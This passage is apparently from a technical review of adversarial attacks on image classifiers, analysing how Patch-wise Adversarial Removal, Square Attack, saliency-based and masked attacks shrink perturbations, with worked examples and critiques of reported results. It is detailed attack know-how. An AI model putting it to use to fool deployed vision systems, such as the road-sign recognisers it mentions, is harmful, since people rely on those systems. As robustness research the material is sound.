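Their Proposition 1 compares two blocks of equal size after a failed step. It states that undoing the step in only one block is more likely to restore the wrong label if that block is the more sensitive of the two. Steps would then fail mostly because of their effect on sensitive blocks, and the attack would keep useless perturbation elsewhere because it shrinks the whole perturbation at once.

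The proof starts from the fact that the initial noise has the same distribution at every pixel, and concludes that the ratio of the step to the existing noise is independent and identically distributed across pixels. Every block is then equally likely to contain a pixel whose ratio passes a given limit. A more sensitive block tolerates less reduction, so by the proof's reasoning it is more likely to pass its own limit.

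This argument has gaps. The ratios have identical distributions only before the attacker draws the starting noise, but a block's sensitivity is specific to one starting image. Once that image is fixed, the paper's formula gives each ratio a variance of δ² divided by the squared noise at that pixel, where δ is the size of the random step, so pixels with little noise have much more variable ratios. The proposition also considers only failed steps, which makes the blocks dependent, because if the change in one block was enough to cause the failure, the others are less likely to be responsible.

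The most serious gap is that the proof treats sensitivity as a limit that a single pixel can cross, while sensitivity actually describes what happens when the attacker weakens the perturbation across a whole block by the same factor. A 16 × 16 colour block has 768 values, and a random step weakens the perturbation in some and strengthens it in others.

Even a linear classifier can violate the proposition. For example, two blocks of equal size might have gradients of lengths 3 and 1. If the starting noise happens to have an effect of −1 in the first block and +1 in the second, and the surplus is 0.5, their sensitivities are 0 and 0.5. But a random step typically changes the first block's effect three times as much as the second's, so the first block causes more of the failures despite its lower sensitivity. The random part of the step matters most here, since in the paper's experiments it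 starts out about 33 times as long as the part that moves towards the original.

The proposition is still plausible as a tendency. Random noise tends to have large effects, in either direction, in blocks with large gradients, and blocks with large positive effects are the ones with high sensitivity. Shi and colleagues also compared a map of κ with a map of how often undoing one step in each block restored the wrong label. They call the two maps "basically consistent" but don't give a correlation.

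### What the maps show

To make these maps, Shi and colleagues added random noise to an image until the classifier mislabelled it, then ran binary search on each of the 14 × 14 blocks. On a small vision transformer, many blocks had a sensitivity of 0 and others were close to 1. The attacker could have removed all the noise from any one of the blocks with a sensitivity of 0, and the classifier would still have mislabelled the image.

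They then compared ResNet-101, a convolutional network, with r26-s32, a hybrid that places a small ResNet in front of a transformer. Removing the noise mattered in only a few blocks on ResNet-101, while sensitivity varied widely across the image on the hybrid. They argue that this unevenness makes transformers hard to fool with existing decision-based attacks, which treat all regions alike.

That conclusion needs more evidence than the maps provide. Shi and colleagues do not state how many images they mapped, and they report no average over a test set. The difference between the networks could also come from the surplus. If the noise landed further past the boundary on ResNet-101, most of its blocks would have a sensitivity of 0 whatever the network's design. To separate the two explanations, one would have to start the perturbations for both networks at the same relative distance past the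 boundary, for example by running boundary search first and then enlarging each perturbation by 10%.

### Reading sensitivity from text

Vision-language models answer questions about an image in text, which can reveal more than a single label. In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide an image into a 7 × 7 grid of blocks and black out one block at a time. A separate text encoder rates how similar in meaning each answer is to the answer for the complete image, and the block's sensitivity is 1 minus that similarity. The whole map takes 50 queries, one for each block and one for the unaltered image.

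The attack then perturbs up to four blocks, starting with the most sensitive, to push the model towards a chosen answer. Across four models and three tasks, the similarity to the chosen answer reached 0.80 to 0.88, compared with 0.67 to 0.74 when the blocks were in random order. The ranking therefore helps the attacker decide where to put a perturbation.

Ai and colleagues black out the original image before they perturb anything, so their method does not measure which parts of an existing perturbation are useful. An attacker could adapt it by restoring one block of an adversarial image at a time and comparing the classifier's answers. For an ordinary classifier that returns one label, the comparison would show only whether the label changed.

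### Interaction between blocks

All these measures test one block at a time, so interactions between blocks can distort them. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) connects such interactions to curvature. Under a simplifying assumption, it proves that the interactions between all pairs of perturbation units add up to

zᵀHz,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the gradient at one pixel value changes when another value changes. For a linear classifier H is zero and the interactions vanish. A sum near zero doesn't rule them out, though, because positive and negative interactions can cancel.

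The formula also suggests that interactions matter most when the perturbation is large. If the attacker halves the perturbation and H stays about the same, the linear effect w·z halves but zᵀHz falls to a quarter. Separate measurements should therefore become more reliable as the perturbation shrinks, and a map made from large starting noise should be the least reliable.

Interacting pixels need not fit into rectangular blocks either. Wang and colleagues grouped neighbouring pixels by the strength of their interaction and found groups that did not match visible objects or parts. In one portrait, one group covered the neck, the hair and other regions with no obvious meaning. A rectangular grid can split such a group, so that each piece looks useless or essential depending on which other pieces are present.

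Testing combinations of blocks would reveal these cases, but 196 blocks form 19,110 pairs, plus larger groups. Ai and colleagues say they score each block separately because there are so many combinations. Shi and colleagues' removal algorithm accounts for some of the blocks' combined effects by testing each block with the earlier removals in place.

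## How does a search over ever smaller blocks remove perturbation?

Shi and colleagues' Patch-wise Adversarial Removal (PAR) algorithm removes all the perturbation from one block at a time, starting with large blocks and moving to smaller ones. Each trial removal takes one query, and the attacker needs to see only the label.

PAR keeps two grids of numbers, which the paper calls masks, with one entry per block. The norm mask holds the l2 norm of the perturbation in each block. The trial mask holds a 1 for every block that PAR may still try and a 0 for every block whose removal has failed. The algorithm repeats these steps:

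1. Multiply the two masks entry by entry and pick the block with the highest product.
2. Set the perturbation in that block to zero and send the image to the classifier.
3. If the label is still wrong, keep the new image and set the block's norm to 0. If the label is correct, put the perturbation back and set the block's trial entry to 0.
4. When every product is 0, halve the side length of the blocks and fill in both masks afresh.

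PAR stops when it runs out of queries or has finished the smallest block size. For ImageNet images the blocks shrink from 56 to 28, 14 and finally 7 pixels a side. (The paper gives each mask as many rows as a block has pixels, which must be a slip, since 56-pixel blocks in a 224-pixel image form a 4 × 4 grid.)

The order in which blocks are tried depends only on their norms, because the trial mask only excludes blocks that have failed. In the first round, this order gives the attacker little information because blocks of random noise have nearly equal norms, except in very dark or bright areas, where clipping to the valid pixel range makes the norms differ more.

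### One round by hand

Suppose a 224 × 224 image carries random noise and is divided into 16 blocks, and the classifier is linear. The blocks' effects add up to 30, and the label stays wrong as long as the total is at least 25, so the surplus is 5. Removing a block's noise keeps the label wrong if the block's effect is no larger than the current surplus. The attacker sees the norms and labels, but not the effects or the surplus.

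| Query | Block (row, column) | Norm | Effect | Surplus before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 10.8 | 1 | 5 | removed |
| 2 | 4, 1 | 10.7 | 0 | 4 | removed |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 10.6 | 6 | 4 | failed |
| 4 | 3, 4 | 10.5 | 2 | 4 | removed |
| 5 | 1, 1 | 10.4 | −1 | 2 | removed |
| 6 | 3, 2 | 10.3 | 4 | 3 | failed |
| 7 | 4, 4 | 10.2 | 1 | 3 | removed |
| 8 | 2, 1 | 10.1 | 0 | 2 | removed |
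| 9 | 1, 4 | 10.0 | 3 | 2 | failed |
| 10 | 2, 2 | 9.9 | 7 | 2 | failed |
| 11 | 4, 2 | 9.8 | 1 | 2 | removed |
| 12 | 3, 1 | 9.7 | −2 | 1 | removed |
| 13 | 1, 3 | 9.6 | 2 | 3 | removed |
| 14 | 4, 3 | 9.5 | 1 | 1 | removed |
| 15 | 2, 4 | 9.4 | 0 | 0 | removed |
| 16 | 3, 3 | 9.3 | 5 | 0 | failed |

The round removes 11 blocks and cuts the l2 norm from 40.2 to 22.4. Boundary search on the same starting perturbation would have stopped at 33.5.

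The block in row 1, column 4 fails at query 9 because its effect is 3 and the surplus is 2. At query 12, PAR removes a block that was pushing towards the correct label, and the surplus rises to 3. The failed block would now pass, but PAR does not retry it at this size.

Running boundary search before PAR gives a worse result here, with a final norm of 25.2 instead of 22.4. Boundary search uses up the surplus by scaling the whole perturbation down to the decision boundary, so PAR can remove only seven blocks. Using the surplus to remove weak blocks reduces the norm more than using it to shrink all blocks alike. Shi and colleagues start PAR directly from the random noise.

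In the next round, 28-pixel blocks form an 8 × 8 grid. Of these 64 blocks, 44 no longer contain perturbation, so their product is 0 and PAR skips them. The other 20 are quarters of the five blocks that failed. If the noise is spread evenly within each block, the four quarters of the block in row 1, column 2 have the largest norms, 5.3 each, and PAR tries them first.

Suppose the four quarters have effects 4, 3, −1 and 0. No surplus is left, so removing either the quarter with effect 4 or the one with effect 3 fails. Removing the quarter with effect −1 succeeds and raises the surplus to 1, and the quarter with no effect can also be removed. These four queries lower the norm from 22.4 to 21.1. The smaller blocks let the search remove useless perturbation that the first round had to keep because it shared a block with useful perturbation.

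### Why the search starts with large blocks

Testing four small blocks one by one takes four queries. The attacker can instead try removing the perturbation from the large block they form, and split it only if that fails. If the removal succeeds with probability p, this takes 1 + 4(1 − p) queries on average, which is fewer than four when p is above 25%.

Shi and colleagues varied the largest and smallest block sizes in attacks on vit_s16, a small vision transformer. In the runs where PAR stopped at blocks of 7 pixels or more, the Boundary Attack used the rest of a 1,000-query limit, so those distances come from both methods. Shi and colleagues do not mention whether the Boundary Attack also followed the runs that went down to single pixels.

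| Largest block | Smallest block | Average PAR queries | Median l2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 7 | 249 | 8.76 |
| 56 | 7 | 247 | 8.62 |
| 28 | 7 | 290 | 9.01 |
| 14 | 7 | 449 | 9.17 |
| 56 | 28 | 50 | 9.67 |
| 56 | 14 | 121 | 9.17 |
| 56 | 1 | 831 | 8.97 |
| 7 | 1 | 970 | 24.93 |

The success rate of removals can be calculated from the query counts. The search from 56 to 28 pixels took 50 queries, of which the first round must have used 16. The other 34 tested quarters of failed blocks, so removal had failed for about 8.5 of the 16 large blocks, a success rate of 47%. The same calculation gives 48% for 28-pixel blocks and 56% for 14-pixel blocks. All three rates are well above 25%. For 112-pixel blocks, a run that stopped at 56 pixels implies a rate of about 19%, which is below 25%, and starting at that size saved no queries on this model.

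Starting with large blocks also removed perturbation more completely. By the time the search reached 7-pixel blocks, about 126 of the 1,024 blocks still held perturbation if it had started at 56 pixels, compared with about 193 if it had started at 14. This is likely because a large block can contain both helpful and harmful pieces, which PAR can remove together if their combined effect is small. If PAR tests the pieces separately, it may fail to remove a helpful piece because it has not yet raised the surplus by removing a harmful one. The search from 56 pixels also has two more rounds to retry failed removals.

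The median of 24.93 for the search that started at 7 pixels is mostly due to the query limit and is not strong evidence against small blocks. A first round over 1,024 blocks doesn't fit into 1,000 queries, so nearly all of these searches must have ended with part of the image untested. With enough queries, the gap between this search and those that started with larger blocks would probably be much smaller.

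Shrinking the blocks from 7 pixels wide to 1 took nearly 600 more queries and did no better than handing the image to the Boundary Attack instead. If noise is spread evenly over the image, a block 7 pixels wide holds about 0.1% of the squared norm and a single pixel holds 0.002%. Even a successful query then removes almost no noise, so Shi and colleagues set a minimum block size.

### How much PAR removes on its own

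For their main tests, Shi and colleagues took 10,000 images that all the attacked models classified correctly. PAR ran until it met one of its stopping conditions. These are results on ILSVRC-2012, the standard ImageNet set:

| Classifier | Median at start | Median after PAR | Mean at start | Mean after PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 (convolutional) | 34.80 | 6.25 | 34.67 | 7.09 |
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 58.60 | 9.19 | 54.71 | 10.60 |
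| r26_s32 (hybrid) | 94.72 | 14.71 | 88.49 | 28.52 |
| vit_s16 (transformer) | 96.25 | 15.10 | 92.94 | 30.75 |
| ti_l16 (transformer) | 122.67 | 25.37 | 121.67 | 58.04 |

The paper gives the pixel range as 0 to 255, but its distances only make sense on a scale from 0 to 1. On the larger scale, a starting norm of 96 would mean that pixel values typically change by a quarter of a grey level, and random noise that small is far too weak to fool a classifier.

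The median fell by a factor of 6.4 on both vit_s16 and ResNet-101. Shi and colleagues designed PAR for the uneven sensitivity of transformers, but at the median it worked just as well on a convolutional network. The mean, however, fell by a factor of 5.2 on ResNet-101 but only 3.0 on vit_s16, so there must have been many images on the transformer from which PAR could remove little.

The medians also fell on other datasets. For vit_s16 on ImageNet-21k, the median fell from 40.52 to 4.33. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 categories, Shi and colleagues used 2,000 images and blocks that shrank from 16 to 2 pixels. The medians on four convolutional networks fell by factors of 5.1 to 5.7.

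A drop in the l2 norm from 96.25 to 15.10 leaves 2.5% of the squared norm. If the starting noise was spread evenly, that is as much as about 25 of the 1,024 smallest blocks contained at the start. *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (2024) attributes PAR's poor visual effects and low query efficiency to this concentration of noise.

PAR's early queries are efficient. On the model r_ti_16, PAR removed about 40 of norm in 60 queries, or 0.673 per query, while the Boundary Attack removed about 38 in 950 queries from the same kind of start. The criticism that PAR is inefficient applies better to its later rounds, where each success removes very little norm. Shi and colleagues suggest handing the result to another attack.

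In a targeted attack, PAR starts from a photograph with the desired label and accepts a removal only if the classifier still returns that label. The perturbation is the difference between this photograph and the original, so each removal restores a square of the original and the result is a collage of the two. On a hybrid model, the median norm fell from 152.3 to 39.8 and the mean from 154.8 to 40.8, a reduction by a factor of 3.8, compared with 6.4 for untargeted attacks on r26_s32. Targeted removal is harder because a removal that changes the label to a third category fails. A norm of 39.8 corresponds to a typical change of 26 grey levels per value, which is easy to see.

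### Halving a single region

*Region-Wise Attack* (Luo and Xu, 2019) uses splitting to decide where to put a coloured sticker on an object such as a road sign. Its untargeted attack first covers the whole image with one colour. It then keeps only the left, right, top or bottom half of the coloured region, querying the classifier once for each. The half that gives the true label the lowest probability becomes the next region. A second version adds two diagonal pairs of quarters to the candidates. If the final region fails to change the label, the attack starts again with another colour.

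Luo and Xu allow the sticker to cover 1.6% of the pixels, which takes six halvings of the region. If every pixel in the region changes by the same amount, the l2 norm falls to an eighth of its original value. With four candidates at each step, this takes only 24 queries per colour. PAR uses 16 queries in its first round alone, but it can end with blocks scattered across the image. Luo and Xu's attack discards half the region at every step and never returns to it, so it may lose a second useful area elsewhere.

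The diagonal pairs reduce this problem but double the number of queries. On CIFAR-10, they raised the success rate from 92.6% with 432 queries to 97.4% with 864. An exhaustive search over sticker positions succeeded on 93.2% of images and took 4,410 queries. Luo and Xu measured success at a fixed region size and did not minimise the l2 norm, so these figures show how efficiently halving finds a region, but not how small a perturbation it can produce.

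Halving the regions doesn't work for Luo and Xu's targeted attack. A large patch of one colour easily makes the classifier wrong but seldom makes it choose the target label, so large regions give little guidance about where to search next. Luo and Xu therefore start with small regions that raise the target label's probability and repeatedly double them. PAR can start with large blocks and shrink them even in a targeted attack, because its starting photograph already has the target label.

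### Splitting blocks while the attack is still running

PAR splits blocks after the classifier has been fooled, whereas Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, split them while searching for the first adversarial example. Their attack uses output scores and changes every pixel value by either +ε or −ε, so it only has to choose a sign for each block. On ImageNet it starts with 32-pixel blocks, 192 of them over the three colour channels.

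The attack measures how much each block would raise the classifier's loss if its sign switched from − to +, and stores these gains in a sorted queue. It then re-measures only the top block. If that block still has the largest gain and the gain is positive, the attack switches it; otherwise the block returns to the queue with its new gain. This saves many queries if gains tend to shrink as more blocks switch. Moon and colleagues give a counterexample in which a gain grows, so the method has no guarantee, but it works well in practice. A second pass switches blocks back to − where that raises the loss. Then the attack splits every block into four smaller blocks with the same sign.

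Most attacks end while the blocks are still large. On 10,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05, the attack fooled the classifier on 98.5% with a median of 237 queries. But it does not reduce the l2 norm, because every value changes by either +ε or −ε, so the norm is always ε√d, apart from clipping. For a 256 × 256 colour image this is 22.17, and Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured exactly that in *Saliency Attack* at all three query limits they tried.

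Dai and colleagues add a third option, leaving a block unchanged. Their search starts with no perturbation, tries +ε and −ε on each 16-pixel block, and ranks the blocks by how far they move the scores towards a wrong label. It applies the change to the best block, splits that block into four, and tries flipping the sign in each quarter. It continues down to single pixels as long as the scores improve, then backtracks to the next-best block. The attack stops once the label is wrong, and it can change only pixels that a separate network has marked as part of a salient object.

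The resulting perturbations are much smaller. At a limit of 10,000 queries, Moon and colleagues' attack had a success rate of 98.5% and a mean l2 distance of 22.17. Confining it to the salient region lowered the distance to 13.47 and the success rate to 96.0%. Dai and colleagues' attack had a distance of 3.63 and a success rate of 92.4%, and changed 3.4% of the pixels. When the limit was raised to 30,000 queries, its success rate rose to 94.8% and its distance to 3.81, probably because the additional successes were on harder images.

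Most of this reduction comes from the search, not the saliency map. On 1,000 images, the same search over the whole image gave a distance of 3.84, compared with 3.71 inside the salient region. The map mainly reduced the number of queries, from an average of 2,563 to 1,958. Confining the search to the background raised the distance to 4.94 and lowered the success rate from 93.6% to 78.2%. A simpler greedy search inside the salient region, with the block size fixed at 32 pixels, succeeded on only 56% of images.

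An attack that starts with no perturbation and adds it avoids most useless perturbation, but it requires the model's output scores. PAR has only the labels, so it has to start with an existing perturbation and remove parts of it.

### When the useful perturbation isn't square

A square grid is set without regard to the image or the gradient. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how this kind of division weakens RayS, a label-only attack that divides the list of pixel values into 2, 4, 8 and more equal parts. RayS flips the sign of the perturbation in one part at a time and keeps the flip if the decision boundary is then closer. When a part contains both values that should flip and values that should not, their contributions offset each other, which Liu and colleagues call gain cancellation. Flipping that part then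 brings little benefit, and RayS has to split further. Liu and colleagues' own attack starts from a pattern based on the image's frequencies and keeps connected areas of that pattern together when it splits. They report higher success rates than earlier label-only attacks, particularly with few queries.

If the two halves of a block have effects of 3 and −3, they cancel, and PAR can remove the block with one query, saving its whole squared norm. Removing only the −3 half would save half as much but add 3 to the surplus, which might let PAR remove several blocks elsewhere. PAR never tries this, because it does not return to a block that it has emptied.

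*Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) replaces rectangles with superpixels, irregular areas whose outlines follow the image. It reports success rates 2.10% higher on average than those of existing attacks, mostly on models with some robustness to attack. The paper also introduces a new search method, so the shape of the areas may account for only part of the gain.

*GreedyPixel* (2025) argues against using blocks of any shape because a block search may miss the best perturbation even with unlimited queries. That limitation is real, but it matters little to an attacker with 1,000 queries for an image of 50,176 pixels.

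### What all-or-nothing removal leaves behind

PAR tests a block's perturbation only at full strength and at zero. If the label would stay wrong at 30% strength but not at zero, PAR keeps the full perturbation, even though scaling it to 30% would leave only 9% of the block's squared norm.

Splitting recovers part of the loss. Suppose the perturbation and its effect are spread evenly over the block. PAR can remove two of the four quarters, then split the other two into eight pieces and remove three of those. After 12 queries, this leaves 31.25% of the block's area and squared norm. The block's norm falls to 56% of its original value, compared with 30% for scaling. Removal beats scaling only if the attacker can find enough effect in less than 9% of the block's squared norm.

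When removing a block fails, an attacker could use another query to test the block at half strength, which would remove three quarters of its squared norm if it succeeded. This can work only while some surplus remains, and each removal of a mildly useful block reduces the surplus. In the worked example, the surplus is gone after query 14, and weakening any one of the five remaining blocks alone would restore the correct label. Their norm could still be reduced from 22.4 to 21.5 by strengthening the blocks with the most effect per unit of squared norm and weakening the others.

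## How does rescaling shift perturbation onto the blocks that matter?

Norm-preserving rescaling strengthens some blocks and weakens others while the total l2 norm stays fixed, so an attacker can use it even when removal has left no surplus. It takes four steps:

1. Multiply the perturbation z by a mask of zeros and ones, or by a set of weights, with one entry per block.
2. Multiply the result by a single number that brings its l2 norm back to ‖z‖₂.
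3. Send the new image to the classifier and check that it lies further past the decision boundary than the old one.
4. If it does, run boundary search to turn the extra distance into a smaller norm.

If a holds the weights and ⊙ multiplies every value in a block by that block's weight, the first two steps give

z' = ‖z‖₂ · (a ⊙ z) / ‖a ⊙ z‖₂.

In the four-block example, the blocks have effects of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the threshold is 8. A mask that keeps only the first two blocks reduces the norm to 1.414 and the effect to 7, which is below the threshold, so the classifier labels the image correctly. Rescaling the masked perturbation back to a norm of 2 multiplies its effect by 1.414, to 9.90. This is above the threshold, so boundary search can shrink the perturbation to a norm of 1.616.

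If a mask keeps a fraction q of a perturbation's squared norm and a fraction p of its effect on a linear classifier, rescaling the masked perturbation to the original norm makes its effect p/√q times the original. The mask above keeps half the squared norm and seven eighths of the effect, so the factor is 1.24. Rescaling helps if this factor exceeds 1, the same condition as for removal.

Step 2 is useful because the masked perturbation often no longer fools the classifier, and boundary search has to start from one that does. It does not change where the search ends, because the search stays on the same line whatever the starting scale. Equal norms also make the comparison in step 3 fair. A score-based attacker can compare the two margins directly. An attacker who sees only labels can compare the directions with one query if the old perturbation was exactly on the decision boundary. If the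 new perturbation is misclassified at the same norm, its direction reaches the boundary at an equal or smaller norm.

The label-only attack Sign-OPT applies this test to random changes of direction. It tries each new direction at the old distance and records only which side of the boundary the point is on (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack*). A label-only attacker should therefore run boundary search before rescaling. With PAR, it was better not to run the search first, because PAR needs surplus perturbation to remove.

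The ideal weights are proportional to each block's effect per unit of squared norm, but rougher weights can work nearly as well. In the example, the label-only sensitivities κ, measured at 1.25 times the original strength, were 0.6, 0.47, 0 and 0. Using them as weights gives a norm of 1.600, slightly smaller than the mask's 1.616 and close to the optimum of 1.569.

Weights can also concentrate the perturbation too much. In the example, keeping only the strongest block does not lower the norm, but halving the other three lowers it to 1.764. When a mask fails the check in step 3, a milder version may still pass.

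### When pixel limits and rounding change the norm

Scaling up the remaining blocks can push pixels past the valid range. Suppose a mask keeps two pixel values, originally 0.5 and 0.75, each with a change of +0.2, and the attacker wants an l2 norm of 0.4. Each change would have to grow to 0.283, but the second value can rise by only 0.25 before it reaches the maximum of 1. After clipping, the norm is 0.378.

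The usual l2 projection does not restore the missing norm. *SDM* (2026) describes this projection as scaling a perturbation down if it exceeds the budget and otherwise leaving it unchanged. To use the full norm, the attacker can raise the first change to 0.312. With many pixels, the attacker can search for the scaling factor that gives the right norm after clipping, which takes no queries because computing the norm doesn't require the classifier. If every remaining pixel reaches its limit before the norm is restored, the mask has to keep more blocks.

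Clipping during the check can also distort the final result. In the example, the two changes should be equal, but after clipping and correction they are 0.312 and 0.25. An ordinary boundary search would shrink both by the same factor, so the imbalance would remain even at norms where neither pixel needs clipping. The attacker can avoid this by rescaling the unclipped weighted perturbation at each step of the search and clipping only where necessary.

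Pixel limits matter most for large perturbations. The random starting noise for the transformer vit_s16 had a median norm of 96, which corresponds to a typical change of a quarter of the pixel range. Concentrating the noise on a quarter of the image without changing its norm would double those changes to half the range. If the original values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about half of them could not change that much in the required direction without leaving that range. Rescaling is therefore better suited to perturbations that removal or another attack has already made small.

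Clipping has little effect when perturbations are small. Shirian and Vadaei's attack clips each perturbation and then projects it onto an l1 budget, without restoring what clipping removed. It still used 98% to 99% of the budget on average. Replacing these two steps with an exact projection changed the success rate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

Rounding to whole grey levels also changes the norm. Each perturbed value moves by up to half a level, and if these errors are evenly distributed, their mean square is 1/12 of a squared grey level. Over a whole 224 × 224 colour image, the errors have an l2 norm of 0.44 when pixel values are scaled to [0, 1]. The squared norms of independent errors add, so a perturbation with norm 2 grows only to about 2.05.

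Rounding to whole grey levels can erase very small perturbations. A change of 0.4 grey levels at every value has an l2 norm of 0.61 and rounds to zero. Concentrating the same norm on a quarter of the image makes each change 0.8 levels, which rounds to 1 and raises the norm to 0.76. The attacker should therefore measure the norm and check the label after clipping and rounding the image.

### Square Attack moves norm between windows

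Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use norm-preserving exchanges to find a first adversarial example. Their attack is score-based, and its l2 version starts with a perturbation of fixed norm ε that does not yet need to fool the classifier. Each round works as follows:

1. Choose two square windows of equal size at random positions, a donor and a receiver.
2. Set the perturbation in the donor to zero.
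3. Scale the receiver's perturbation and a new pattern to length 1, and add them together.
4. Scale the sum so that the receiver holds all the norm that the two windows held before.
5. Keep the change if the scores move towards a wrong label.

The new pattern has two peaks of opposite sign that fade towards the edges, and its sign is random in each colour channel. If the donor's norm in a channel was 0.4 and the receiver's was 0.3, the receiver ends up with a norm of √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5.

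The attack also reuses norm lost to clipping. Suppose ε is 5 but clipping has reduced the total norm to 4.9. The missing squared norm is 25 − 24.01 = 0.99, or 0.33 for each of the three channels. The attack adds this to the receiving window, whose norm in that channel becomes √(0.25 + 0.33) ≈ 0.76 instead of 0.5. Only the two windows change, and the receiver gets all the squared norm they held plus the missing amount. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that the total norm is then exactly ε before the next clipping.

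The windows shrink during the search, as PAR's blocks do. With a limit of 10,000 queries on a 224 × 224 image, their side length falls from 71 pixels to 4. Unlike PAR's blocks, the windows can lie anywhere in the image, and a region that has lost its perturbation can regain some later.

On 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 5, Square Attack failed on 0.7% of images against a ResNet-50 and took a median of 170 queries on the rest. SimBA-DCT, an earlier score-based attack, failed on 12.7%. On images where all the compared attacks succeeded, the median was 116 queries for Square Attack and 446 for SimBA-DCT. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that SimBA's steps are at right angles to one another, so a later step can't undo a poor one.

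These results do not show how much the exchange itself contributes. In their l2 tests, Andriushchenko and colleagues changed one design choice at a time, either the pattern or the starting perturbation, and every variant still moved norm between windows. The pattern clearly matters, since using independent random signs for each pixel raised the failure rate from 0.7% to 3.3% and the average number of queries from 616 to 1,050.

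Square Attack stops as soon as the label is wrong, so its perturbations have a norm close to 5, a typical change of about 3.3 grey levels on a 224 × 224 image. An attacker could continue the same exchanges after success, which would be norm-preserving rescaling with randomly chosen blocks. They would run boundary search, set ε to the new norm, accept only exchanges that increase the margin, and repeat.

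*Guessing Smart* (2018) reweights the Boundary Attack's random step instead of the perturbation. It makes the step larger at pixels that already differ strongly from the original image and smaller elsewhere, without changing the step's total length.

### What happens when a mask confines the attack to one region?

In *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples*, Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020) confined an attack to part of the image from the start. At each of 250 steps, their white-box attack computed a change of about one grey level per pixel value, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient, and multiplied it by a fixed mask. They set no norm limit, so they could compare the norms the attack produced.

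Ozbulak and colleagues tested nine masks: a central square, a frame along the edges and a random selection of pixels, each at three sizes covering roughly 17%, 28% and 45% of the image. None of the masks depended on the classifier. They computed the attack's gradients on one of three ImageNet networks and tested whether the result also fooled another. For each of the six ordered pairs of networks, they started with 2,000 images on which the unmasked attack had also fooled the second network. On average, 76% of the masked versions also fooled the second network.

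These are the mean l2 norms for the smallest mask of each type:

| Source and target network | No mask | Centre | Random | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to VGG-16 | 7.35 | 6.55 | 8.11 | 9.86 |
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 6.39 | 5.33 | 7.41 | 10.1 |
| VGG-16 to AlexNet | 6.91 | 4.01 | 5.20 | 6.07 |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | 3.62 | 3.41 | 4.43 | 4.64 |
| ResNet-50 to AlexNet | 6.79 | 3.54 | 4.59 | 4.77 |
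| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 3.76 | 2.79 | 3.81 | 4.32 |

The small centre mask reduced the mean l2 norm for every pair, by 6% to 48%. Larger centre masks were less effective, and the largest reduced the norm for only three of the six pairs. The frame masks increased the norm in 14 of 18 cases. Without a mask, 83% to 94% of pixels changed, compared with about 15% with the small centre mask. The mean l-infinity norm rose for every pair (for the AlexNet to VGG-16 pair, it rose from 0.07 to 0.15), although 43% of individual masked examples had a lower l-infinity norm than their unmasked versions.

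The comparison with no mask probably overstates the benefit of masking, because Ozbulak and colleagues averaged the masked norms only over examples that still fooled the second network. If 24% of the examples no longer fool it after masking, and their unmasked norms were 1.5 times the average, the mean norm of the remaining examples is 16% lower even if no perturbation has shrunk. This could explain the whole reduction for transfer from AlexNet to VGG-16, but hardly the 48% reduction from ResNet-50 to AlexNet.

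In the linear model, confining an attack to a random 17% of the pixels should make the required norm about 2.4 times larger, but with the random masks the actual factor was between 0.68 and 1.22. This raises another doubt, because it means the unmasked perturbations were probably much larger than necessary and therefore easy to improve on.

A better test of location is to compare the centre mask with the random mask of the same size. The norm was 19% to 28% lower with the centre mask for all six pairs. The centre pixels are also adjacent, which could help lower the norm, but the frame's pixels are adjacent too, and the frame did worse than random pixels every time. This is good evidence that location matters, though the masks may have kept different sets of images.

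### Steering a fixed budget towards sensitive pixels

Shirian and Vadaei reward changes to sensitive pixels, which shifts perturbation toward them while the attack is running. Their l1 budget allows an average change of 4 grey levels per value, and the limits on individual pixels are around 12 levels.

The method scales a saliency map to an average of 1, subtracts 1, and rewards the absolute change at each pixel in proportion to the result. This rewards changes to pixels of above-average sensitivity and penalizes changes to those below average. Without the subtraction, the method would reward larger changes everywhere, and on ImageNet this simpler reward lowered the success rate from 24.0% to 20.4%.

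The table shows how the weight given to the reward affected attacks on a robust ImageNet transformer, with 500 images.

| Weight of the reward | Success rate | Share of perturbation in the most sensitive 10% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0% | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 32.6% | 16.4% |
| 0.2 | 36.8% | 19.0% |
| 0.35 | 40.8% | 21.2% |
| 0.5 | 41.2% | 22.7% |
| 0.75 | 43.0% | 24.5% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 25.7% |

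Success rises from 24.0% to 40.8% as the weight increases from 0 to 0.35, then levels off. With 500 images, the differences between the last four rows are too small to mean much.

Shirian and Vadaei ran their controls at a weight of 0.2. With a randomly shuffled map, the success rate was 29.2%, so 5.2 of the 12.8 percentage points gained with the real map did not depend on knowing which pixels were sensitive. They attribute this part to uneven redistribution itself, which seems to help the search. The reversed map gave 23.4%, about the same as no map. Smoothing the real map left it almost as effective, at 36.2%. This is encouraging for block-based rescaling, which also lacks detail about single pixels.

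Across ten robust models, the reward raised the success rate by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points over the best of three comparable attacks. However, an established l1 attack adapted to the same limits did better on the same transformer, succeeding on 69.0% of 1,000 images, compared with 36.0% for the attack using the reward.

This experiment uses an l1 budget, so its results do not show that the l2 norm can fall. Shirian and Vadaei report that the fraction of the image effectively carrying the perturbation fell from about 0.82 to 0.56 on ImageNet. If they compute this fraction the way Shirian and colleagues compute effective support, the l2 norm rose by about 20%, which may explain part of the higher success rate. An l2 version of the experiment would have to hold the l2 norm fixed and let the l1 norm change.

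### Rescaling after the attack has succeeded

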